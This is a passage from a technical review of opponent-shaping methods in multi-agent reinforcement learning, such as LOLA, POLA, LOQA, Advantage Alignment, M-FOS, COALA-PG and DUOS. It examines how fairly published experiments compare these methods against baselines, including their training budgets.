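
LOLA-PG estimates the cross-derivative by multiplying the opponent's rewards by the gradients of the log-probabilities of both players' actions. The estimate is right on average but noisy. Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 games, with both players' policies fixed during each batch. A batch that large is even harder to get from a real opponent than the Reciprocator's 2,048 games.

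LOLA-DiCE uses a later estimator, DiCE, that lets standard software compute higher derivatives from samples. In Zhao and colleagues' set-up, LOLA-DiCE plays its sampled games in a simulator against a copy of the opponent, so it has the opponent's parameters, unlimited practice against the current opponent, and full knowledge of how the game works. An agent that beats LOLA-DiCE without these has overcome three advantages, provided that LOLA-DiCE was working well.

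LOLA-OM has the fewest advantages. It fits a model to the opponent's observed moves and uses the model's parameters in place of the real ones. How well this works depends heavily on the game. In the IPD, a memory-one policy is five probabilities, which an agent can estimate from a modest number of rounds. LOLA-OM came second of nine in Lee and colleagues' tournament.

In the Coin Game, the opponent's policy is a neural network. Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so an agent can't recover the opponent's actual weights by watching its moves. Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA-PG agents, which have access to those weights, picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. Pairs of LOLA-OM agents, which estimate the weights from the opponent's moves, managed about 60%. Naive pairs collected coins indiscriminately, or about 50% their own colour, so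 LOLA-OM achieved only about a third of LOLA-PG's improvement by this measure.

A win over LOLA-OM in the Coin Game is therefore much weaker evidence than a win over exact LOLA in the IPD. Exact LOLA has everything it needs, and its assumption about the opponent is also true if the opponent is a naive learner. LOLA-OM is only slightly better than the naive learner in the Coin Game. Before counting a win over LOLA-OM, a researcher should show that LOLA-OM beats a naive learner in the same code. The Coin Game score that Zhou and colleagues quote for LOLA comes from this version, so we can learn little from it about how the Reciprocator compares with LOLA at full strength.

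### What SOS, COLA and POLA repair

Three later methods each fix a different fault in LOLA, and a comparison needs whichever of them fixes the fault that would affect the experiment.

Stable opponent shaping (SOS) interpolates between LOLA and LookAhead, which has strong theoretical guarantees of convergence, according to *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024). In the toy game, LookAhead stays at $x=0$ for any $\eta$, so a mixture of the two ends up between 0 and $2\eta$. At $\eta=3$, where LOLA alone loses 6, the right mixture would reach $x=2$ and the best possible return. SOS is the version to include when LOLA's scores swing widely or fail to settle during training.

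Consistent LOLA (COLA) addresses a false assumption that arises when two LOLA agents play each other: each computes its update as if the other will take a naive step. COLA instead learns a pair of update rules in which each player's prediction of the other's update matches the update the other makes. This matters in self-play and in matches between shapers, but much less against a naive learner, where LOLA's assumption is correct.

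Proximal LOLA (POLA), the method of Zhao and colleagues, addresses a subtler fault in LOLA, whose result depends on how the policies are parameterised even when their behaviour is identical. In the toy game, suppose player 2's parameter is $z$, with $y=2z$. The game is the same, but a gradient step in $z$ now moves $y$ four times as far. LOLA with $\eta=0.25$ earned 0.875 before the change and earns 2 after it.

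Zhao and colleagues found the same effect in the IPD. When they rewrote the five-parameter policies in different coordinates, LOLA stopped finding tit-for-tat, even though every policy was still available to it. Neural networks make the problem worse because many sets of weights can produce the same policy. The problem also affects fitted opponent models, because the experimenter has to choose the form of the model and LOLA's update changes with that choice.

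POLA avoids this by limiting how far a policy's action probabilities may move, instead of its parameters. Player 1 looks for a new policy that earns a high return while staying close to its old one, expecting the opponent to respond with a similarly limited update. Solving this exactly is usually intractable, so the working versions approximate it with repeated gradient steps. An appendix to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* lists 100 to 200 steps for the opponent's expected response in one set of experiments. Each update usually needs many sampled games too, so POLA takes more compute to run as a baseline than LOLA.

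The evidence for POLA is good. With memory-one policies and exact returns, Zhao and colleagues counted how many of 20 runs ended in something close to tit-for-tat. Tuned LOLA always reached it when the policy was a table of probabilities, but with neural networks it failed when the reward for cooperating was low. POLA succeeded with both. They then gave the agents recurrent networks that could remember the whole game. LOLA-DiCE often learned always to defect, while POLA-DiCE cooperated with itself almost every time and still defected against a player that always defects. Adding 2 to the original LOLA paper's payoffs and then dividing by 3 gives the payoffs in this second experiment, apart from rounding, so LOLA failed at the same dilemma it had been known for solving.

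POLA-DiCE also did better than LOLA-DiCE in the Coin Game, with and without a fitted opponent model. Zhao and colleagues warn in a footnote that their LOLA scores for this game can't be compared directly with the original ones. These results suggest that Zhou and colleagues were right to doubt LOLA-DiCE in the Coin Game, but instead of leaving it out, they could have replaced it with POLA-DiCE, which already had public code.

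The original LOLA can reasonably represent the family by itself when the policies are simple tables and the opponent is a naive learner, as in the match that produced the -1.30. It represents the family poorly when the policies are neural networks, when the opponent's parameters must be estimated in such a game, or when the opponents are also shapers.

### LOQA

LOLA and POLA both simulate the opponent's learning step, which is slow and takes a lot of memory. LOQA, short for learning with opponent Q-learning awareness, does without the simulation. It relies on the opponent's action values, $Q^2(s,b)$, meaning the total reward that the opponent can expect after taking action $b$ in state $s$. LOQA assumes that the opponent chooses its actions with probabilities

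$$\hat\pi^2(b\mid s)=\frac{\exp Q^2(s,b)}{\sum_{b'}\exp Q^2(s,b')}.$$

Player 1's behaviour affects these values and therefore the predicted probabilities, and LOQA can follow the gradient of that effect. For example, if player 1 defects more often after the opponent defects, the opponent's value for defecting falls and the formula predicts less defection.

LOQA assumes that the opponent's action probabilities follow a specific formula. If cooperating is worth 1 more to the opponent than defecting, the formula predicts that it will cooperate 73% of the time. An opponent that always picks its best action would cooperate every time. It would also keep defecting for as long as defecting was worth more, even if the difference changed slightly. Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge that LOQA can't shape opponents that don't act according to their action values. LOQA also uses the opponent's actual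 value function, although an agent that sees the opponent's rewards could use its own estimate instead.

Aghajohari and colleagues trained ten LOQA agents, froze them, and had them play the Coin Game against other frozen policies on a 3×3 board. LOQA agents averaged a reward of 0.3 per step with each other, close to the 0.35 of two fully cooperative players, and -0.05 against a player that always defects. POLA did about as well against the defector, at -0.03, but took 8 hours to train, compared with 2 hours for LOQA.

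They also tried larger boards, but those results are weaker evidence for LOQA than they seem. All three LOQA runs passed the "strong" threshold on boards up to 6×6, while no POLA or M-FOS run passed it on any board larger than 3×3. Aghajohari and colleagues set that threshold high because LOQA reached much higher returns on large boards, so the threshold depended on the result it was meant to test. They also took the settings for POLA and M-FOS from those methods' public code and kept them for every board size. LOQA may well scale better, but a fair test would have fixed the threshold first and tuned all three methods on the larger boards.

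### The self-play objection to LOQA

Zhou and colleagues complain that LOQA has only shaped copies of itself, which is nearly accurate. LOQA agents train against their own current and past versions. When Aghajohari and colleagues removed self-play in one experiment, the agents did almost as well but cooperated with each other a little less. Both players were presumably still LOQA learners, though, and the LOQA paper doesn't include a test against a naive learner that is still learning.

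LOQA can still be used as a comparator, although nobody knows how it would do against a PPO opponent. Its update needs shared games and an estimate of the opponent's action values, and a researcher can get both even if the opponent is a PPO agent instead of another LOQA agent. The lack of evidence is another reason to run the match.

The objection is also applied inconsistently. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the Coin Game only in self-play, so the same standard would rule out the only LOLA score that Zhou and colleagues quote for that game.

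The objection has more force when a paper claims that its agent shapes naive learners during a single run, because LOQA wasn't designed for that setting. Beating LOQA there would prove little, although losing to it would be informative. If the claim is that two copies of an agent learn to cooperate, LOQA is one of the most relevant baselines available. Zhou and colleagues make this kind of claim when they pair two Reciprocators in the Coin Game. Those agents earned about 0.25 per step and LOQA agents earned 0.3, but the two teams used different versions of the game, so ranking the agents would require a new experiment.

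Getting LOQA to work in that experiment may take time, as re-runs of both LOQA and Advantage Alignment have failed. The LOQA paper also gives conflicting settings for the 3×3 Coin Game, with a discount factor of 0.7 and a batch of 8,192 games in the main text but 0.96 and 512 in the appendix.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, a paper for the ICLR 2025 conference, reduce LOQA to a simpler rule. They keep two assumptions: that each agent learns to increase its own return, and that it picks actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their value. The rule uses advantages. An advantage $A_t$ is the amount by which the action taken at step $t$ was better than the player's average from that position. An ordinary learner reinforces actions according to its own advantage, and Advantage Alignment replaces this with

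$$A^*_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t.$$

The sum in brackets measures how well the game has gone for player 1 so far, $A^2_t$ is the opponent's advantage from the current step, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. Player 1 reinforces actions that help the opponent when the sum is positive and actions that hurt the opponent when it is negative.

In the IPD, leaving later rounds aside, cooperating lowers player 1's payoff by one point and raises the opponent's by two. If $S$ is the sum in brackets, the rule favours cooperating when $2\beta\gamma S$ is greater than 1. A player that the opponent has just exploited has a low or negative $S$, so it learns to retaliate. The trained agents in Duque and colleagues' experiments do behave much like tit-for-tat. Setting $\beta$ to zero gives back the ordinary learner, as setting $\eta$ to zero does in LOLA, so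 the same control is available.

Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's update has a similar form to Advantage Alignment's, but this doesn't justify leaving LOLA out of a comparison that includes Advantage Alignment. The proof requires the gradients of the opponent's log-probabilities to form an orthonormal basis, and networks that share weights between states generally don't satisfy this. Duque and colleagues also prove that Advantage Alignment's extra term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so it can't move an IPD pair out of mutual unconditional defection. Every method in a comparison should therefore start from the same policies.

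Advantage Alignment needs access to the opponent's advantage, which depends on the opponent's rewards. Duque and colleagues handled this well in a bargaining game where each player normally knows only its own valuation of the items. They made the valuations public so that Advantage Alignment wouldn't have an unfair edge over the PPO baseline. PPO agents bid high for everything and did poorly against each other. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated, but ordinary PPO agents exploited them. The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other, and a player that always bids high couldn't exploit them.

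In Commons Harvest, a game in which seven players share apple bushes that die if overpicked, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 on a normalised scale and the next best method scored 0.94. These are scores for the best of ten training runs, so they show what the method can achieve more than what it usually achieves. In the Coin Game it performed about as well as LOQA. (Duque and colleagues give the penalty for a taken coin as -3, where most papers have -2.)

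All of these tests use frozen policies, and the published algorithm trains both players with Advantage Alignment. If self-play disqualified LOQA, it would disqualify Advantage Alignment too. Advantage Alignment is nevertheless becoming the method from this family that researchers use on larger problems. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to train language models because it handles complex settings with a manageable amount of compute.

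### A test in simulated investment

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, February 2026) applies Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulation of investment under climate risk. Over 100 simulated years, five companies decide how much capital to spend on reducing the risk, and three investors decide which companies to fund. With the default settings, self-interested agents already did about as well as the group could, so there was hardly any dilemma. Duque and colleagues therefore made spending on climate risk 70 times as effective, which opened a gap between individual and group interests.

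The baselines for Advantage Alignment were two forms of PPO. In IPPO each agent learns independently, while in MAPPO the agents share a centralised value estimate during training. Advantage Alignment finished with the highest total wealth. It also reached the same final climate risk as the PPO agents while spending less on reducing it, apparently because it spent at the right moments.

The paper is unusually open about why it has no other shaper as a baseline, and some of its reasons are better than others. Best response shaping, a method that trains against an approximation of the opponent's best reply, reportedly needs about 48 GPU-hours per run even in the Coin Game, whereas the investment experiments took about 4. LOQA's formula needs a finite list of actions, and here companies choose from a continuous range. (The appendix to the earlier Advantage Alignment paper does include a section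 on LOQA's gradient for continuous actions, so an adaptation may be possible.)

The case against LOLA is weaker. According to the paper's table, LOLA can handle continuous actions and has a practical running time, and it fails only because nobody has used it at scale. The text, however, describes it as not designed for continuous control. Requiring prior use at scale is also a poor way to choose baselines, because it would rule out every method's first use at scale.

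One set of parameters controlled all the Advantage Alignment companies and another controlled all the investors. With the baselines chosen, the experiment shows that a group trained this way does better than a group trained with PPO, but not that one Advantage Alignment company could lead independent PPO companies to cooperate. Testing that would require mixing the two kinds of company.

The PPO agents did not share parameters. Duque and colleagues had found that sharing made Advantage Alignment more stable but hurt PPO, so they compared the best version of each. That comparison is fair to both methods, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the shaping term. Isolating that effect would require PPO agents that also share parameters and differ from the Advantage Alignment agents only in $\beta$.

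Their analysis of why the method works suggests another control. During training, an agent's estimate of its future rewards lags behind its improving policy, so its actions keep turning out better than expected. The sum of past advantages is therefore positive on average, and the agents begin by favouring actions that help everyone, however the others have behaved. This bias fades as the estimates catch up, but at a certain strength it is the same as training on the group's total reward.

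Some of the cooperation may therefore come from agents temporarily favoring the group's reward rather than from shaping. Duque and colleagues trained PPO agents on the summed rewards, and these fell behind once there were more than two companies and two investors. But those agents shared rewards throughout training. A closer control would give PPO agents a share of the others' rewards that shrinks at about the rate the bias fades.

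## Comparing with shapers trained over many of the opponent's learning runs

LOLA looks one learning step ahead, so it does well only if the experimenter's choice of $\eta$ makes up for the later steps it ignores. M-FOS and its relatives learn the opponent's whole response by training on up to millions of complete learning runs. This can produce a very strong agent, but one that is hard to compare fairly with an agent that meets its opponent only once.

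### How M-FOS works

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, place one game on top of another. The inner game is an ordinary one, such as the IPD. In the outer game, called the meta-game, a single move is the choice of a policy for one whole match. A lifetime in the IPD runs as follows:

1. Both players start with random policies.
2. They play a match, and M-FOS receives its return from that match as its reward.
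3. The opponent updates its policy with its own learning rule.
4. A neural network, the meta-policy, reads both players' policies from the match just played. This pair of policies is the meta-state. The network outputs the policy that M-FOS will use in the next match.
5. After 100 matches the lifetime ends, and a fresh opponent takes the old one's place.

Between lifetimes, a standard training algorithm adjusts the meta-policy to raise the total reward over a lifetime. With $\theta^1_t$ and $\theta^2_t$ for the two policies in match $t$, $\mu_\omega$ for the meta-policy and $f$ for the opponent's learning rule, the problem is

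$$\max_\omega\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}V^1(\theta^1_t,\theta^2_t)\Big],\qquad \theta^1_{t+1}\sim\mu_\omega(\cdot\mid\theta^1_t,\theta^2_t),\qquad \theta^2_{t+1}=f(\theta^1_t,\theta^2_t).$$

M-FOS has a reason to shape its opponent because it maximises the sum of its returns over all matches. If it plays tit-for-tat in match 10, it may earn less in that match than it would by defecting, but the opponent's next update then favours cooperation, and M-FOS can benefit from this in the 90 matches that follow. A naive learner maximises only its return in the current match, so it has no reason to accept a lower return now for higher returns later.

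M-FOS is "model-free" in the sense that it doesn't use the formula for the opponent's learning rule, $f$. Unlike LOLA, it only observes the rule's effects, so it can shape a learner whose update has no usable gradient. It also doesn't need the opponent's payoffs in the IPD.

M-FOS still needs opponents it can reset, and in matrix games it takes their policies as input after every match. In the Coin Game, where the opponent's policy is a neural network, Lu and colleagues use a version without access to that policy. This version's meta-policy takes the games from the last episode as input and outputs a set of numbers that steers a second network's play.

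### M-FOS's published results

In the IPD, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways. One was PPO. The other was a genetic algorithm, which tries many random variations of the meta-policy and keeps the best. The scores below give M-FOS first and its opponent second:

| Opponent | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | -0.51 / -2.14 | -0.745 / -1.69 |
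| LOLA | -1.03 / -1.02 | -0.73 / -2.09 |
| M-MAML | -0.84 / -1.52 | -0.67 / -1.86 |

The main M-FOS table reports the result from the better of the two training methods for each opponent, which is -0.51 against the naive learner and -0.73 against LOLA. The score against the naive learner is a large improvement on LOLA, which earned -1.30 against the same learner despite having a perfect model of it. The score against LOLA depends on the training method. When trained with PPO, M-FOS didn't exploit LOLA at all, and both players scored about as well as two cooperators.

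Picking the better of two versions for each opponent gives M-FOS one more attempt than the other methods had. A researcher who re-runs M-FOS should choose its training method before seeing the scores, or give every other method two attempts.

The naive learner's score of -2.14 is worse than mutual defection. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates often enough, then alternates between defecting and a policy close to extortion. Under extortion, the opponent still earns most by cooperating, but the extortioner takes the larger share of the gain. The naive learner keeps adjusting to a policy that M-FOS has already dropped, and it loses points each time.

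Lu and colleagues checked this explanation with a faster opponent, which was given M-FOS's next policy in advance and took a thousand gradient steps towards the best reply before playing. M-FOS still earned -0.71 against it, this time by settling on a strategy close to pure extortion.

Two M-FOS agents cooperate with each other, scoring -1.01 each, but only after a special training schedule. Each agent starts by playing naive learners, and the probability of playing another M-FOS agent gradually rises to one. "M-FOS" can therefore mean an agent trained to exploit naive learners or one trained to cooperate with other M-FOS agents, and a paper that uses it as a baseline should specify which.

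### Two simpler relatives that work well as controls

M-MAML, which Lu and colleagues built as a baseline, learns only a starting policy, optimized to earn the most over a lifetime in which both players follow the naive update. In the scored run, M-MAML is a naive learner that starts from this policy, which is usually close to tit-for-tat.

M-MAML therefore measures the effect of a good starting policy. Two naive learners that start at random average -1.98 each, but when one of them starts from M-MAML's policy, they earn -1.25 and -1.28. Nothing else about the players changes, so the starting policy accounts for the improvement. Evaluations of agents that begin from a learned policy should include this control, because the starting policy alone may produce much of the cooperation.

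The starting policy can matter even more in other games. In Chicken, each player can swerve or drive straight, and both lose 100 points if neither swerves. LOLA tends to drive straight after its first update. M-FOS normally begins with a random policy, and it lost that way, scoring -0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its first policy too, it won with 0.5 to LOLA's -1.5.

The other simple shaper is the Good Shepherd (Balaguer et al., 2022), which learns one policy over many lifetimes of naive learners and then plays it unchanged. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi et al., 2024) describes it as a simplified M-FOS that has no memory and updates only between lifetimes. In a matrix game it needs to see only the previous round. Comparing it with a more elaborate shaper shows whether adapting during the opponent's lifetime achieves anything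 that a good fixed policy can't.

Khan and colleagues ran this comparison while testing their own method, SHAPER. They used the Coin Game and a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma that takes longer sequences of moves. The figures are rewards per episode, with the shaper first and the naive learner second:

| Shaper | Coin Game | Grid-world prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 4.63 / -3.35 | 22.44 / 21.49 |
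| Good Shepherd | 5.44 / -4.17 | 16.16 / 24.35 |
| M-FOS, evolution strategies | 3.13 / 2.27 | 15.49 / 23.88 |
| M-FOS, reinforcement learning | 0.94 / -0.23 | 7.42 / 7.28 |

In the Coin Game, the Good Shepherd's fixed policy earned more than any of the adaptive ones. Khan and colleagues conclude that flaws in the game let simple strategies succeed, and they consider it inadequate for studying shaping over long sequences of actions. A high score there is weak evidence that a new shaper adapts to its opponent, unless the shaper also beats the Good Shepherd. Adapting did help in the grid-world dilemma, where SHAPER earned about 6 points more than the Good Shepherd.

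The two M-FOS rows differ only in how Khan and colleagues trained the agent. M-FOS earned two to three times as much with evolution strategies, which compare many slightly altered copies of a network, as with reinforcement learning. A paper could report a comfortable win over M-FOS just by training it with reinforcement learning.

The comparison also changes if the aim is for both players to do well. In the Coin Game, the combined reward was 5.40 for M-FOS (trained with evolution strategies) and its opponent, and 1.28 for SHAPER and its opponent.

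### Putting the lifetime into memory

SHAPER replaces the two levels of M-FOS with one recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. SHAPER keeps this memory until the opponent's lifetime ends, whereas an ordinary recurrent player clears it after each match. The memory can therefore hold what the opponent did earlier in the match and how its behaviour has changed since its first match. Khan and colleagues train the network with evolution strategies against naive learners.

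COALA-PG uses a similar network but trains it by reinforcement learning. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, later an ICLR 2025 paper, designed it around a detail that affects how strong the baselines are. A learner usually updates on a batch of $B$ games at once, so one move in one game has only about $1/B$ of the influence on the update. But the update then changes how the opponent plays in all $B$ games. COALA-PG therefore credits a move in game $b$ with

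$$\frac{1}{B}\,\big(\text{rest of this match in game } b\big)+\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b'=1}^{B}\big(\text{all later matches in game } b'\big).$$

Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed M-FOS's update from its public code and found that it lacks the first $1/B$, so with their batch of 16 games, the current match is weighted 16 times too heavily relative to the future. Agents trained this way mostly learned to take the immediate gain. In the sampled IPD, groups of these agents ended up defecting against one another, while COALA-PG agents cooperated with one another.

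The "M-FOS" in this experiment differs slightly from the original because Meulemans and colleagues gave it COALA-PG's single network instead of M-FOS's two. They also searched the same range of settings for each method, chose the settings using three training runs, and reported results from five new runs. Their comparison is therefore a good test of the missing factor's effect. But it can't show how COALA-PG would do against the M-FOS that Lu and colleagues trained in the IPD, which learned from exact returns and did cooperate with itself.

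COALA-PG's behaviour also depends on its training partners. It extorts naive learners when trained only against them. When three-quarters of its partners are naive learners and the rest are other COALA-PG agents, it still extorts the naive learners but cooperates with the COALA-PG agents. Without any naive learners in training, the agents fail to cooperate.

Meulemans and colleagues explain that an agent learns how to reward and punish by watching naive learners respond. In their account, agents with this skill then resist extortion by one another, so cooperation becomes the better option. A researcher who wants a cooperative COALA-PG baseline therefore has to reproduce the mixture of training partners as well as the algorithm.

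*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis and colleagues, 2026) also works with agents of this kind. Lee and colleagues group their method with SHAPER and COALA-PG because its agents also act on their own history when deployed. In all of these methods, the trained network stays fixed during the scored run and only the agent's memory changes. The agent still appears to adapt, so a comparison should state whether "learning" means changing the weights or using the memory.

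### Learning an update rule

DUOS changes its policy's weights during the scored run, using a rule produced by the training beforehand. After each match, a small network receives the following for each of the five situations that a memory-one policy covers: how often the situation arose, how often the opponent cooperated in it, and DUOS's own chance of cooperating and average reward.

The rule then outputs a change between -1 and 1 in the log-odds of cooperating in each situation, and DUOS applies these changes to its policy. A change of +1 raises a 50% chance of cooperating to 73%, so DUOS needs at least three matches to go from 50% to 95%. M-FOS, by contrast, can switch to any policy between two matches.

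Lee and colleagues train the rule by adding random noise to its changes and reinforcing whatever led to better returns later in the lifetime. They replay each starting position four times and judge each replay against the other three. No gradient passes through the opponent's learning. At first, 40% of the training weight goes to matches between copies of DUOS, 40% to matches against naive learners, and 20% to matches against players that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. Six more rounds then add opponents trained to exploit the current rule.

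DUOS and M-FOS use different rewards in self-play, which affects comparisons of how well each cooperates with its own kind. When DUOS trains against a copy of itself, each copy is rewarded with the average of the two players' returns. In a symmetric game, a rule that raises this average also raises what one copy can expect to earn, so the shared reward doesn't make DUOS altruistic, but it does remove the conflict between the copies during training. M-FOS's self-play schedule trains two separately initialised agents, each on its own reward, which is a harder problem. If DUOS cooperates more readily with itself than M-FOS does, the shared reward could be part of the reason.

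The methods learn different things in advance and need different things later:

| Method | What it learns beforehand | Usual training opponents | What it needs in the scored run |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | How to choose its next policy | Naive learners, sometimes followed by self-play | Opponent's policy in matrix games |
| M-MAML | Its first policy | Naive learners | Opponent's policy and a formula for its own return |
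| Good Shepherd | One fixed policy | Naive learners | The previous round |
| SHAPER | A network with a lifetime-long memory | Naive learners | Its own observations |
| COALA-PG | A network with a lifetime-long memory | Naive learners, sometimes mixed with its own kind | Its own observations |
| DUOS | A rule for updating its policy | Itself, naive learners, fixed players and exploiters | The last match's moves and its own payoffs |

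### Counting the experience

Lee and colleagues list enough settings for their IPD tournament to calculate how many matches each method played in training. M-FOS received 1,024 updates, each based on 4,096 lifetimes of 100 matches, so it played about 419 million matches before its first scored one.

| Method | Training lifetimes | Matches per lifetime | Training matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 10 million | 50 | 500 million |
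| M-FOS | 4.2 million | 100 | 419 million |
| COALA-PG* | 384,000 | 20, in 16 parallel games | 123 million |
| DUOS | 1 million | 100 | 102 million |
| LOLA-OM, Reciprocator, naive learner | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These totals are for one trained copy of each method. M-FOS learned more per match than its total suggests, because it trained on exact returns, which contain no noise from sampled play. The DUOS figure leaves out the training of its exploiters, which took at least another 1.8 million lifetimes. A scored lifetime lasts 50 matches, so M-FOS trained for the equivalent of more than 8 million scored lifetimes.

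A paper should report training beforehand separately from practice during the run, because only the practice has to be repeated for each opponent. M-FOS trains once and can then play any number of opponents. The Reciprocator, as Lee and colleagues ran it, needs about 100,000 practice matches for every new opponent, so after roughly 4,100 opponents it would have used as many matches as M-FOS. Someone who expects to meet a single opponent would prefer the Reciprocator's training requirements, while someone deploying an agent to a large population might prefer M-FOS's.

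A large training budget doesn't always help an agent, and a designer can test whether it did by scoring an earlier version of the same agent. Lee and colleagues report this comparison for DUOS, which had about 60% of its training lifetimes in the six rounds with exploiters. In the IPD tournament, DUOS scored 2.182 with those rounds and 2.162 without them, a difference well within the uncertainty. But in Matching Pennies, the rounds raised its average from 0.029 to 0.073.

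### When the units hide the difference

Training experience is easy to miscount in the Coin Game because agents play many games in parallel. With the settings that Lee and colleagues took from the original M-FOS code, M-FOS trains for 1,000 lifetimes. A paper could accurately report the same run as 16,000 episodes or, counting the 512 parallel copies separately, as 8.2 million games or 131 million steps.

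The first version of the Reciprocator paper reports 32,000 steps for the Reciprocator and 512,000 for M-FOS, or 1,000 and 16,000 episodes at 32 steps per episode. If the M-FOS lifetimes lasted 16 episodes, as in the original settings, M-FOS needed 1,000 lifetimes. A graph that measures the Reciprocator in episodes and M-FOS in lifetimes would therefore show them learning equally fast, although M-FOS used 16 times as many episodes.

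Parallel games could change the ratio again. If the Reciprocator played 2,048 games at once and M-FOS kept its original 512, the difference in total steps would be only fourfold. It is safest to report the total number of game steps across all parallel copies, along with the number of times the opponent started afresh.

Zhou and colleagues' more general objection to this family is that learning a meta-game has "exponential sample complexity", for which they cite a 2023 analysis by Fung and colleagues. The exponential growth could come from the number of meta-states. In the IPD, the meta-state consists of ten probabilities, five for each player. If each could take only ten values, there would be 10 billion meta-states. Players that remember two rounds need 21 probabilities each, which raises the number to $10^{42}$.

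A learner that had to try every meta-state separately would never finish, but a neural network can apply what it learns about one policy to similar ones. M-FOS succeeded in the IPD with far fewer than 10 billion matches. The exponential result is therefore a good reason to expect difficulty in larger games, but it is less useful for predicting how much training a particular baseline needs. To find that out, a researcher has to measure the baseline's performance as training continues.

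### Whether a pre-trained shaper should play LOLA

Meulemans and colleagues decided not to train COALA-PG against LOLA, for a reason that applies to any shaper trained over many of its opponent's learning runs. LOLA learns at the same pace as a naive learner, so its entire learning run is one lifetime in COALA-PG's training. COALA-PG would train over many such lifetimes, each with a fresh LOLA, and would learn in detail how LOLA responds. LOLA would never observe COALA-PG's updates, which happen between lifetimes. Meulemans and colleagues consider this unfair to LOLA and expect that COALA-PG would extort it as it extorts naive learners.

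They apply the reason consistently. They train COALA-PG against M-FOS, which also learns across lifetimes, and the two end up cooperating, each scoring about 0.85 where full cooperation scores 1. They use LOLA differently, training groups of LOLA agents and comparing how well those groups cooperate.

The prediction of extortion is less certain. Lu and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment, training M-FOS against LOLA, with mixed results. M-FOS exploited LOLA heavily when trained with a genetic algorithm, but reached cooperation when trained with PPO. COALA-PG also uses PPO in the IPD, although its corrected update might find an exploit that M-FOS missed with PPO.

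The asymmetry also has two parts that a designer can remove separately. The shaper has trained against LOLA specifically, and it keeps updating between lifetimes, when LOLA can't observe it. Leaving LOLA out of the shaper's training removes the first advantage, and freezing the shaper before the scored run removes the second. Even with both changes, the shaper still has far more general experience.

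The tournament of Lee and colleagues comes close to this design, with LOLA-OM as the opponent. The extortion disappears. M-FOS earned 1.66 per round to LOLA-OM's 1.53, and COALA-PG* earned 1.46 to LOLA-OM's 1.37. All four scores are far below the 3 points for mutual cooperation, so neither shaper did well. (COALA-PG* had also trained on shorter lifetimes than it played in the tournament, which may have weakened it.)

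The objection of Meulemans and colleagues therefore holds for a shaper that trains against LOLA, and such a match would mainly measure how exploitable LOLA is. A shaper that has not trained against LOLA can still be matched with it, provided that the paper reports how the shaper was trained. Researchers could also tune LOLA beforehand, for example by searching for the best look-ahead step over the shaper's training opponents.

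### Testing a pre-trained shaper fairly

The same tournament shows why unseen opponents matter. M-FOS trained against naive learners with the same step size as the tournament's naive learner, and it earned 3.88 against that learner. Against LOLA-OM, a kind of learner it had not trained against, M-FOS earned only 1.66 despite 419 million matches of practice. An ordinary naive learner with no practice earned 2.60 against LOLA-OM.

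DUOS had a slightly harder test because it trained against learners with step sizes from 1 to 10 and was tested against one with a step size of 25. Its score of 3.96 against this naive learner is good evidence that its rule works on faster learners than those in training. But that learner was still the same type, and it also took exact gradient steps. A stronger test would exclude whole algorithms from training and report scores against familiar and unfamiliar learners separately, to show how much the agent's score drops.

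A pre-trained shaper is most useful as an adversary, especially if it has trained against the very agent it is meant to exploit. Lee and colleagues test DUOS this way by freezing its update rule and training a new exploiter against it. The exploiter sees DUOS's current policy before every match and chooses its own policy in response. In the IPD, the exploiter earned only 0.078 more per round than tit-for-tat would earn against the same rule.

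This makes a good result easy to interpret, because the exploiter had more information and practice and still gained little. It also compares the exploiter with tit-for-tat, a sensible alternative because it does well against DUOS without any training. But a poor exploiter makes any agent look safe, so a researcher should show that the same training procedure succeeds against something known to be exploitable, such as a naive learner.

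In a paper's results, pre-trained shapers belong in their own group, with their training listed, separate from agents that learn only during the scored run.

### Shaping language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* extends the approach to large language models with a method called ShapeLLM. It needed a new design because standard transformers, the networks behind most language models, have no direct counterpart to SHAPER's recurrent memory. The shaper still influences its opponent only by playing the game while the opponent learns. In the IPD, Matching Pennies and Chicken, it led opponents into positions it could exploit. In Stag Hunt and a more cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, it improved the results for both players.

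The paper's control, a pair of naive learners, can't show whether the shaper needed to adapt. To test that, the researchers could freeze the shaper's policy and let a fresh opponent learn against it, as Lee and colleagues did with DUOS, or train a fixed policy, as in the Good Shepherd.

Language models also make two of the five conditions harder to hold equal. A model trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma may already be able to play tit-for-tat, so neither player starts from nothing. Both players should start from the same model, and that model, before any further training, should play the same opponents as an additional baseline.

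The other difficult condition is the number of opponent lifetimes the shaper trains on. Each one requires training another language model from its starting point, so repeating M-FOS's 4.2 million is infeasible. A shaper trained on far fewer may learn patterns specific to one model and training recipe. The most informative extra test would therefore use an opponent with a different language model and a learning algorithm that the shaper didn't encounter in training.

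## Comparing with methods that add reward or penalty actions

Every shaper discussed so far influences its opponent only by playing the game. Other methods give agents an incentive channel, an extra action that directly raises or lowers another agent's reward. Agents with this channel can induce a great deal of cooperation, but some of it would appear whichever agent had the channel, so a comparison has to separate the effect of the channel from the effect of the agent's method.

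### What a fine does to the dilemma

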